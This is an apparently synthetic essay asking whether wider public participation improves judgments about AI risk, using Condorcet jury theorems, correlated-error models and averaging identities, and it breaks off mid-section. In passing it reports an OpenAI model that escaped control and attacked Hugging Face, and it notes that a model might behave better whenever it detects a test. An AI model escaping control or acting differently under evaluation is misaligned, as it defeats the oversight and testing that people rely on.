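# Does wider participation improve judgments about AI risk? The epistemic arguments and the objections from expertise and secrecy

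## The claim and the judgments it concerns

Epistemic democracy is the view in political theory that democratic procedures are valuable at least partly because they tend to reach correct decisions. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", whereas more familiar defences of democracy rest on fairness, equality or freedom. Some supporters of epistemic democracy now apply it to artificial intelligence. Very few people judge how dangerous an AI system is and what to do about it, and these supporters argue that the judgments would more often be right if a larger and more varied group took part.

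Hélène Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a worldwide consultation on AI in three stages. AI models would first ask the public what it wants, then people would discuss AI online, and finally citizens' assemblies, made up of randomly selected people, would hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Landemore writes that the slower stages would add, among other things, "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss", where the narrower range is a handful of AI models summarising the public's input. The general claim is that, for a given judgment about AI risk, a larger and more varied group would be right more often than the small circle of specialists who make that judgment now. The claim does not require that everyone take part or that specialists be excluded.

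### Accuracy and legitimacy

Landemore's essay ends with a different claim, that "we owe people a say" in what will disrupt their lives. This claim is about legitimacy, or who is entitled to decide, and it could be true even if wider participation made the decisions slightly worse. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, recalls that the philosopher David Estlund used a coin flip to argue that a fair way of deciding may still not be good enough. A coin flip favours nobody, but on a question with two possible answers it is right only half the time.

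Writers often treat the two claims as one. Landemore cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project drew principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas the resulting model gave less biased answers than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and Landemore concludes that public input can improve a model as well as confer legitimacy. The experiment tested a claim about quality, but it measured a model's behaviour rather than anyone's judgment about a risk. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), an earlier call for a global assembly on AI, rested more on representation. It argued that randomly selected groups make recommendations that better match the wider population's preferences and win acceptance more easily. Such recommendations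 can still contain factual mistakes.

Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* distinguishes two theses. The descriptive thesis is that democratic procedures tend to track the truth, and the normative thesis is that they must do so to be legitimate. Epistemic democrats accept both. Someone who accepts the normative thesis but rejects the descriptive one has a reason to favour epistocracy, in which those who know more either rule or have extra weight in decisions. Proceduralists reject the normative thesis and can accept or reject the descriptive one. Evidence about accuracy bears only on the descriptive thesis, so a finding that panels of ordinary people estimate AI risk poorly would not affect the argument for participation based on what people are owed.

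### A short history

Aristotle suggested that many people, each with some good sense, may together judge better than the few best, just as a feast with many contributors can be better than one provided by a single host. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet expressed this idea mathematically for majority votes. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that free discussion lets people exchange error for truth, and in the 1920s John Dewey described democracy as a joint inquiry into problems that ordinary people feel first. Later theorists mostly defended democracy as fair, until what scholars now call the epistemic turn. Estlund argued that the authority of democratic decisions depends partly on their doing better than chance. Anderson, in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), compared three models of how democracies gain knowledge and preferred Dewey's because it accounts for the diversity of participants,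 the interaction of voting and discussion, and feedback such as elections and protests. Landemore, in *Democratic Reason*, presented the recent work as a revival of Aristotle's argument and went further than most. According to Vandamme's *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (2019), Landemore holds that, given good conditions for deliberation and majority rule, a democratic procedure is likely to outperform any undemocratic one, including a council of experts, on most political problems.

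### Which questions have a right answer

We can call a procedure accurate only if there is a standard of correctness that makes an answer right however people arrived at it. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen put this requirement first in an influential 1986 definition. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes Cohen as requiring a standard independent of current consensus and vote outcomes. Without that condition, the majority would be right by definition, and the claim that majorities are usually right would be empty.

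Having a standard does not guarantee that one can apply it. Williams compares epistemic democrats to early chemists, who needed an accurate thermometer to learn the temperature of water but needed to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, one must know that an election was reliable to trust the decision, and know that the decision was correct to trust the election. Hannon's main response is to calibrate the procedure by testing it on questions whose answers nobody disputes, then extend the result to disputed ones. This assumes that whatever made the procedure reliable on the easy questions is also present on the hard ones, which may not be true.

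How serious the problem is for AI depends on the judgment in question, and "AI risk" covers at least five kinds.

Capability forecasts are the most straightforward of these judgments. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, perhaps less than a year away. The extrapolation started from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time, including unreleased ones). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Such a forecast can later be checked against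 what happened, provided the forecaster said beforehand what would count as "full".

Estimates of the chance of a harm also have a standard, but they are much harder to check against it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models "very unlikely" (misalignment is, roughly, an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If no catastrophe follows, that outcome will fit a chance of one in ten nearly as well as one in a million. With hundreds of numerical forecasts, one can check whether events rated at 10 per cent happen about a tenth of the time, but there is no such series for catastrophes, and a rating of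 "low" gives no number to score. People can check sooner whether an estimate rests on false premises. The same commentary describes how Anthropic revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its automated filters that it had not noticed for eleven months.

Diagnosing an incident means establishing what happened and why. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, reported that METR helped investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI model that had escaped control, and that METR's staff went through thousands of log entries. What the model did, and in what order, is a matter of fact, even if the logs contain too little information to establish it.

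People dispute whether a judgment about how much risk is acceptable for what benefit can be correct. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model would bring forward a class of medicines by two years and has a one in ten thousand chance of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. They could still disagree about whether its developer should release it. Epistemic democrats typically hold that such a question has a correct answer, which is whichever option better promotes justice. Vandamme offers a thinner standard: a good decision picks suitable means to its ends and is impartial, in that it gives nobody's fundamental interests less weight for morally arbitrary reasons. Experts may do better by one criterion and the many by another, so people who disagree about who decides better can easily be using different criteria. Many proceduralists refuse to ask which decision is correct. They point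 out that reasonable people disagree about what justice requires, and argue that anyone who judges the decision against a theory of justice has already taken a side, so what remains is to decide fairly. If they are right, the decision about acceptable risk cannot be accurate or inaccurate, and the case for participation in it has to rest on legitimacy. Surveys and panels can help estimate what level of risk a population would accept once it knew the relevant facts, but whether the population would be right to accept it is a separate question.

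Clear commitments give reviewers a standard for judging whether an institution kept them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how this judgment can differ from an estimate of harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. These findings are compatible because crossing the threshold is a question about Anthropic's commitments, not about how dangerous the models are. The difficulty is that the institution under review also writes the standard. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy.

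Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, makes similar distinctions and adds emergency response as a separate task. Emergency response seems better understood as several tasks. Within hours, officials have to diagnose what has happened, estimate the harm if they do nothing and decide what sacrifices are acceptable, and they may be good at some of these tasks and bad at others.

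### Who makes these judgments now

In late 2026, developers' safety teams, government testers, outside evaluators and a few advisory panels do most of this work. The developers' teams come first because they hold the data. Anthropic's August report alone is 186 pages long. Governments test models through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Advisory panels, such as the scientific panel on AI the United Nations set up in 2025, mostly assess published research.

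The role of outside evaluators has grown quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to IT之家, the METR team has six members, who use Anthropic's offices and hardware and have about the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, though it can require certain kinds of cuts. Critics quoted in the IT之家 article still see room for conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

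Six people widen participation only slightly, and they are people of a particular kind. Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in frontier models and be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. Theorists of group judgment instead use "independence" to mean that, given the truth, one person's error does not make another's more likely. Evaluators with no financial tie to a developer may have read the same papers and trained in the same methods as its staff, and so make the same mistakes. Financial independence also does not bring cognitive diversity, which is difference in how people represent a problem and search for answers.

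### Five ways of taking part

Much of the disagreement over the value of participation comes from people picturing different activities. Voters choose between options, and the majority's choice can be more reliable than a single voter's under the conditions of Condorcet's theorem. When people give numerical estimates, averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel. People who deliberate exchange evidence and arguments, so they can combine facts that each of them held separately. One person's approach may get past a point where another's is stuck, a benefit that Landemore draws from mathematical results on diverse groups. People can also participate simply by reporting facts that decision-makers lack. A nurse who reports that patients are acting on a chatbot's wrong advice needs no view about AI risk as a whole.

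Reviewing others' reasoning is another kind of judgment, because a reviewer can find a gap in an argument without having a better estimate to offer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

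Landemore's phrase about catching what others miss fits reporting and reviewing much better than it fits voting. If each reader independently has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in a risk assessment, the chance that at least one of *n* readers spots it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 per cent for five readers and 95 per cent for sixty. If the same sixty people voted on whether the assessment was sound, on average only three would have seen the flaw, and they would lose by 57 votes to 3 if the rest trusted what they read. They would first have to persuade the others through discussion. This calculation also leaves out false alarms, which increase with the number of readers too, and someone has to be able to tell them from real flaws.

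### Two objections

One objection to the claim is that these judgments need specialist knowledge. Hannon retells an example from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, in which a town must decide whether to build a bridge and the only open question is whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can work that out, and putting it to a vote would be pointless and dangerous. Xiyue similarly says that an assembly usually lacks the knowledge and time to diagnose a technical incident in AI.

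The other objection is that much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Only the danger from malicious use is an information hazard in the usual sense, a risk that arises from spreading true information, although Anthropic has also defended redactions by saying the material could speed up other AI developers. The objections from expertise and secrecy need separate answers, because a person may have the skill to interpret the evidence but no access to it, or the reverse. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR stated its highest-level conclusions freely, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on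 both sides remained quite unsure what to make of it. Extra interpreters might help most with evidence like that, but the redactions prevent them from seeing it.

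## Majority voting among many judges

Condorcet worked out the first jury theorem, a result that states when a majority is more likely to be right than an individual and how this changes with group size. It applies when a group decides by majority vote between two possible answers, exactly one of which is right. "Has this model crossed the threshold its developer set?" is a question of that kind. Epistemic democrats and their critics still argue about Condorcet's theorem more than any other jury theorem.

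### Condorcet's theorem

Let *n* people vote, with *n* odd so that there are no ties. Each has the same competence *p*, which is the probability of giving the right answer, and their votes are statistically independent. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The majority is right whenever *k* is more than half of *n*, so its accuracy is

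P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

As the group grows, P(*n*) rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Independent voters with the same competence behave like repeated tosses of one biased coin, and over many tosses the share of heads settles close to the coin's probability of heads. If each voter's competence is 0.55, about 55 per cent of a very large electorate votes correctly, so the majority is right.

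Adding two voters to a group shows why accuracy also rises along the way. They can change the outcome only if the existing votes split by a margin of one. They correct a wrong decision if the right answer was one vote behind and both vote for it, and they overturn a right decision if it was one vote ahead and both vote against it. The ratio of the first probability to the second is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is each voter's competence. At a competence of 0.8, the new voters are four times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. At 0.55 the ratio is only about 1.2, but adding them still improves accuracy.

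The table gives the percentage of cases in which the majority is right.

| Competence of each voter | 9 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 38 | 16 | under 0.1 |
| 0.51 | 52 | 58 | 74 |
| 0.55 | 62 | 84 | 99.9 |
| 0.60 | 73 | 98 | over 99.9 |
| 0.80 | 98 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

Nine experts with a competence of 0.8 reach a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. A thousand and one citizens at 0.55 do better, at about 99.9 per cent, although each is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The same number of citizens at 0.45 are right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. It takes roughly 420 citizens at 0.55 to match the nine experts, and more than 10,000 at 0.51. The result therefore depends mostly on whether people's competence is above or below one half, and by how much. Whether the public's competence on questions about AI is above one half is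 an empirical question that the theorem cannot answer.

Competence may also depend on the size of the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, members of large, anonymous groups may feel less responsible and put less effort into judging. If each citizen's chance of being right slips from 0.55 in a small group to 0.51 in a group of 1,001, the larger group's majority will be right 74 per cent of the time, instead of the 99.9 per cent it would reach at 0.55.

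A judge's average accuracy can also hide failures in the cases that matter. Suppose one AI model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw, and a judge calls every model safe. This judge is right 99 times in a hundred but misses every flaw, and a thousand such judges would miss every flaw too. The usual modern version of the theorem rules this out by requiring each judge to be more likely right than wrong both when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The sixty readers of a risk assessment in the earlier example fail that requirement, because only one reader in twenty sees a flaw when there is one.

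Very specific propositions cause a similar problem. To use the encyclopedia's example, people may be good at recognising that global temperature will rise but poor at recognising that it will rise by 2.3 degrees. "Full recursive self-improvement will begin in the second half of 2027" is similarly specific, so even if it is true, most sensible people may vote against it beforehand.

### Unequal judges and more than two options

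Real judges differ in competence, and Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) allowed for this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. They proved that a large enough group of independent voters is still almost certain to be right as long as average competence stays above one half.

However, this version only describes what happens as the group grows without limit. It does not guarantee that each enlargement helps, which is usually what someone deciding whether to widen a panel wants to know. If citizens who are each right with probability 0.55 join the same nine experts, and everyone has one vote, accuracy falls from 98 per cent to about 92 per cent by the time 42 citizens have joined. It does not return to 98 per cent until more than 300 have joined. Adding a moderate number of citizens to an expert panel can therefore make it less accurate than adding none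 or adding a very large number.

Accuracy does not fall in this way when organisers draw the whole group at random from one population, rather than adding citizens to a committee of specialists. A larger citizens' assembly drawn this way is a bigger sample of the same mix of people, and its expected accuracy rises with its size.

Weighting votes by competence also prevents the fall. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that, for independent voters, the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. An expert at 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39 and a citizen at 0.55 gets 0.20, so one expert counts for about seven citizens. With these weights, the 42 citizens raise the panel's accuracy slightly, from 98.0 to 98.3 per cent. A voter at 0.5 gets zero weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because someone who is reliably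 wrong provides as much information as someone who is equally reliably right, as Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*.

The weights would support epistocracy only if the estimates of competence behind them were accurate. David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but rejects epistocracy, partly because nobody can identify those people beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead, and that excluding people on that basis can make the group less accurate.

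Voters could also learn how competent they are. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models groups of AI systems or people in which voters answer practice questions, learn after each whether they were right, and abstain from the final vote unless they have become confident enough in their reliability. This removes many weak votes without anyone having to rank the voters. But it needs practice questions of the same kind as the real one, with answers that arrive quickly. Short-term forecasts of AI capabilities could supply such questions, unlike estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

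Many decisions also have more than two options, such as releasing a model, releasing it with restrictions or holding it back. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right option and 35 and 25 per cent chances of choosing the two wrong ones, the right option wins outright about 61 per cent of the time with 51 voters and 96.5 per cent of the time with 1,001. List and Goodin also compared plurality with four more elaborate voting rules and found little difference in accuracy with more than about fifty voters, but they did not consider vetoes or unanimity requirements.

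This requires much less competence of each voter, since people can be wrong more often than not and still choose well together. As with the original theorem, though, a large group will probably choose wrongly if a misconception is even slightly more attractive than the truth. If two of the numbers are swapped, so that each voter has a 0.40 chance of choosing one wrong option and a 0.35 chance of choosing the right one, a thousand voters will choose the wrong option 96.5 per cent of the time.

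### When everyone relies on the same source

The examples so far all assume that voters' errors are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same report, learned the same method or began from the same hypothesis. Each of these is a common cause, a shared source that can mislead many people at once.

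Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large group is still almost certain to be right, as the theorem predicts, if the average correlation between votes is small enough. But Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a small jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more begins to help.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) identifies a more serious problem. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate signal about the truth, but in a real trial all the jurors interpret the same body of evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, a thousand careful jurors will draw the same wrong conclusion from it as one would.

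In their model, a juror's competence is the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal interpreter would, one who knows all the evidence but not the truth. If every juror's competence exceeds one half, then as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading. The probability that the majority matches the truth approaches but cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

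Suppose everyone relies on the same source, which misleads in 20 per cent of cases. If M is the probability that the majority reads the source correctly, the majority is right with probability 0.8M + 0.2(1 − M), since misreading a misleading source leads to the truth by luck. A single expert who reads the source correctly 80 per cent of the time is right in 68 per cent of cases. A majority of nine such experts is right in 79 per cent, and adding more experts cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

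Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later built this into a general theorem. They noticed that Condorcet's two main assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Making votes independent requires holding fixed everything the voters share, including their evidence. But that evidence may be misleading, and then each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assumed only that people face helpful circumstances more often than equally unhelpful ones. Under that assumption, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but even very large groups are not practically infallible. Accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. This seems the most believable form of the theorem, though it still assumes that everyone is equally competent.

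A group needs new evidence to get past the ceiling. If three sources are each misleading in 20 per cent of cases, independently of the others, one person who reads all three correctly and goes with the majority of them is right 89.6 per cent of the time. That is better than any number of people reading one source. But the new sources may also share a hidden cause of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on one patient, whose physiology may make all the tests unreliable. Separate safety tests of one AI model could likewise all fail, for instance if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

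Like lay people, specialists who trained in the same methods and work from the same company data face a limit on how accurate they can be as a group, and they reach it with a small panel because they read the evidence well. After that, another expert of the same kind adds almost nothing, but someone with a different source of information may add a lot, even if they are a worse judge overall.

Extra readers help most when the evidence is ambiguous. If each reader has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the best reading of the evidence, the majority reaches it 62 per cent of the time in a group of nine and 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001. The ambiguous evidence that METR saw at Anthropic could be such a case. Extra readers who were at least slightly better than chance at interpreting technical material would bring the group to the best reading of Anthropic's data, but any errors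 in the data would still affect that reading.

### Shared sources in judgments about AI

Most people who form a view about AI risk have never tested a frontier model. They depend on news coverage, which in turn depends heavily on statements from the laboratories, so an error in those statements can spread to many people at once. For example, Anthropic did not notice a gap in its automated filters for eleven months. During that time, every citizen, journalist or biosecurity specialist who judged the risk on the assumption that the filters were complete made the same mistake. Polling more of them would not have exposed the gap, but one person testing the filters might have.

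AI models are a newer common cause, because people increasingly ask them about questions they cannot assess on their own, and a small number of models could advise a large part of any electorate or assembly. Landemore's proposed consultation would build such an influence into the procedure. It would first use AI models to ask the public what it wants, so one model's framing of the questions could reach every participant.

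Surprisingly little reliance on a shared leader can mislead a majority. In a standard model of opinion leadership, each voter copies the leader with probability *r* and otherwise makes an independent judgment, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. For citizens with a *p* of 0.55, this drops below one half once *r* passes about 9 per cent. Beyond that point, the majority in a large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, even though more than nine in ten votes may still be independent. For experts with a *p* of 0.8, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. A real disadvantage of relying on many weak judges is therefore that a leader can mislead them much more easily than good judges.

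Consulting the AI adviser may still be sensible for each person. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, a citizen who copies it half the time goes from 55 to 72.5 per cent accuracy. But a group of 1,001 such citizens, which would have been right 99.9 per cent of the time without the adviser, is now right only about 90 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the group's accuracy without the adviser, since real citizens are never fully independent. If their other shared sources mislead them more than one time in ten, a good AI adviser could improve the group's judgment as well as the individual's.

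Correlation also makes it dangerous to count votes as if they were independent. Strnad, who studies organisations that decide by online vote, gives an example with 3,000 voters whose competence is about 0.525 and one whose competence is 0.731. If all are independent and their votes are weighted optimally, the group is right 99.7 per cent of the time. If the 3,000 have all relied on one internet post, they amount to a single weak voter. If the organiser does not realise this and keeps the old weights, the 3,000 outvote the better judge and the group's accuracy drops to 52.5 per cent. Eleven voters copying the same post would be enough to cause this.

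A natural precaution is to ask several AI models. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (September 2026), Sasahara, Naito and Fujie analysed what a user who does this would see. They assumed, as Condorcet did, that the advisers are independent and that each has the same probability of being right on a yes-or-no question. They then compared the chance that the majority is right with the chance of a visible split, defined as at least two advisers on each side.

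As the number of advisers grows, the probability that the majority is right and the probability that the user sees a split both approach certainty. With twenty advisers that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, yet the user sees a split in about 61 per cent. The probability of a correct majority climbs faster than that of a split when the advisers' accuracy is above 0.8, and more slowly below it. This is because, with *n* advisers of accuracy *p*, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))ⁿ and the chance of near-unanimity like *p*ⁿ, and the two rates are equal when *p* is 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, from 14 advisers on at an accuracy of 0.7 and from 6 at 0.6.

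Disagreement among advisers does not by itself show that the method has failed, but a narrow vote is a reason for less confidence. If fourteen advisers each have a 0.7 chance of being right, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

The paper contains no data from real models, and its main results assume that advisers err independently, which is in doubt. It bears only indirectly on common causes of error. Independent advisers would split at a predictable rate, so a panel that splits less often, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, may share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". In their simulations, correlated advisers split less often than independent ones and could be unanimously wrong more often. A user who gets identical answers from five models cannot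 tell from the answers alone whether the agreement is evidence that they are right or the result of a shared error. The same uncertainty applies to a poll of many people who consulted those five models. Researchers would have to measure how strongly the errors of leading models are correlated on questions about AI risk, and the correlation could turn out to be modest.

### Two objections to using the theorem

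Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise two objections to using the theorem to argue for democratic control of AI. They discuss who should choose the norms that AI systems follow rather than how dangerous the systems are, but both objections apply to some extent to judgments about risk.

Their first objection is that experts can use the theorem too. If majorities are more reliable than individuals, a majority of experts is more reliable than a single expert, and the vote can be restricted to these better judges. This is correct on Condorcet's own assumptions, and it seriously weakens the simple argument from numbers. A majority of a thousand citizens who are each right 55% of the time is more reliable than a majority of nine experts who are each right 80% of the time. But a majority of 101 such experts is more reliable than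 the thousand citizens, so there is little need for the public's votes if that many independent experts can be found.

Defenders of wider participation can reply that nobody knows for certain who the experts are. This has some force for moral questions, where a record of success is hard to establish, but less for forecasting or computer security, where people have records. A better reply is that the hundred experts will probably not be independent. If they share training, data and employers, the common-cause ceiling may keep their majority's accuracy well below 100 per cent. A wider group whose members draw on different sources can have a higher ceiling even though its members are individually weaker. Those who make this reply give up the idea that numbers alone favour the public. Defenders of expert rule can respond by recruiting experts from other disciplines and countries. The disagreement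 is then about who has different evidence, which may be the public on some questions and a second laboratory on others.

The other objection is that the theorem assumes there is a right answer. Steingrüber and Baum observe that many people favour democratic approaches to AI because they are unsure what is morally right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could know it. People with these doubts cannot easily argue that majorities tend to find the right answer.

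The jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which is a problem for judgments about how much risk is acceptable, but not for forecasts, estimates of harm or diagnoses of incidents. A defender of democracy may reply that if there is a right answer about acceptable risk, a majority is more likely to find it, and if there is none, voting has made the judgment no less accurate. But the theorem also requires voters who are more likely to be right than wrong, and someone who doubts that we can know moral truth, even if it exists, has no obvious reason to assume that they are.

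The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two less demanding versions of the argument for majority voting. In the first, the standard of correctness can be something a society constructed before the vote, such as a shared principle about acceptable danger, instead of a truth independent of all human minds. In the second, each person votes on whether a policy serves his or her own interests, which people may be fairly good at judging. If the correct policy is defined as the one that serves most people, a majority vote tends to find it under assumptions much like Condorcet's. This second version fits AI risk poorly, because its definition of correctness depends on how many people a policy serves and not on how much is at stake for each. A release that slightly benefits 60 per cent of the population and exposes the other 40 per cent to a serious danger would count as correct.

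## Averaging many numerical estimates

Some judgments about AI risk are numerical, such as how many weeks remain until AI systems can do a given kind of research unaided, or how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. When everyone gives a different number, no answer has a majority, but an organiser can average the answers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that nearly 800 people at a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median, the middle guess when all are ranked, was off by only nine pounds.

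Averaging requires something different of each person than voting does, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone whose estimates are always far from the truth can still improve the average if they err in the opposite direction from the others.

### The diversity prediction identity

Let *θ* be the true value, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the estimates of *n* people, and *c* the mean of those estimates. Then

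(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

When a crowd's estimate is the mean of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The social scientist Scott Page named this the diversity prediction theorem. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring these errors and averaging them gives the variance, the crowd's squared error, and a cross term that is zero because differences from a mean add up to zero. The identity holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the people who gave them are competent or independent.

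Suppose AI systems will in fact reach some milestone in 70 weeks. Three experts estimate 50, 55 and 60 weeks. The table shows what happens when two trios of newcomers join them.

| Estimates | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 60 | 55.0 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225.0 |
| The same, plus 40, 80, 100 | 64.2 | 437.5 | 403.5 | 34.0 |
| The same, plus 20, 30, 40 | 42.5 | 954.2 | 197.9 | 756.3 |

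The members of both trios are less accurate on average than the experts, though the newcomer who says 80 is as close as the best expert. The first trio improves the panel's estimate because two of its members guess too high, which offsets the experts' low guesses. The second trio errs in the same direction as the experts and makes the estimate worse. Three newcomers would improve this panel if their mean fell between 55 and 115. That mean could be nearly three times as far from the truth as the experts' mean if it was too high, but it would have to be closer than the experts' mean if it was too low.

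*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives a possible real-world example. American households know little macroeconomics, yet on average they predicted the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. This is only one episode, and a group that habitually expected high inflation would also have appeared to predict it.

Before the outcome is known, nobody knows whether the experts' estimate is too high or too low. If anyone did, they could correct it without adding people. The practical case for a wider group is therefore that, over many questions, people with different sources of information are less likely to err in the same direction. Suppose nobody is biased in either direction, each person's errors have variance *σ*², and any two people's errors have correlation *ρ*. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* estimates is then *ρσ*²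 + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*. The second term shrinks as people join, but the first does not, so shared causes of error limit the benefit of averaging, much as they limit the benefit of voting.

If experts' errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the expected squared error of their mean cannot fall below 120, however many experts there are. For eight people whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 30, it is 112.5. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, credit the decision researcher Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that less expert but independent judges can outperform better judges whose errors are correlated. A bias that everyone shares adds its square to the expected squared error, and adding more people with the same bias does not reduce it.

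### Why the identity does not show that diversity helps

More varied estimates do not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though variance carries a minus sign in the identity. Romaniega (2023) explains why in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Both terms on the right depend on the same estimates, so a change that raises the variance usually raises the average individual error too, and the identity does not determine which rises more. In the table, the second trio raised the variance from about 17 to 198, and the crowd's squared error more than tripled.

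Romaniega also shows that improving individual accuracy is a more reliable way to reduce the crowd's error than increasing diversity. The crowd's squared error lies between zero and the average individual squared error. Making individuals more accurate lowers that upper limit, so a large enough improvement must reduce the crowd's error. Making estimates more varied may not reduce it. The variance can never exceed the average individual squared error, so enough extra variety must raise the upper limit.

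Page made this mistake in a lecture that Romaniega quotes, reasoning that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members are alike. But in a later book, Page warned that choosing the most diverse group possible makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

Defenders of diversity can still make two claims. If two groups have the same average individual squared error, the group with more varied estimates has the more accurate mean. And for anyone who cannot tell the good judges from the bad, using a group's mean does at least as well, in squared error, as picking a member at random would on average. But this second claim only compares a group with its own members, and it holds for experts as well as citizens, so it cannot show that the citizens' average would beat the experts'.

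### When people see each other's estimates

People rarely estimate AI risk without having heard what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this affects a crowd. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for answers close to the truth. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's mean, everyone's estimates, or no information about the others' answers.

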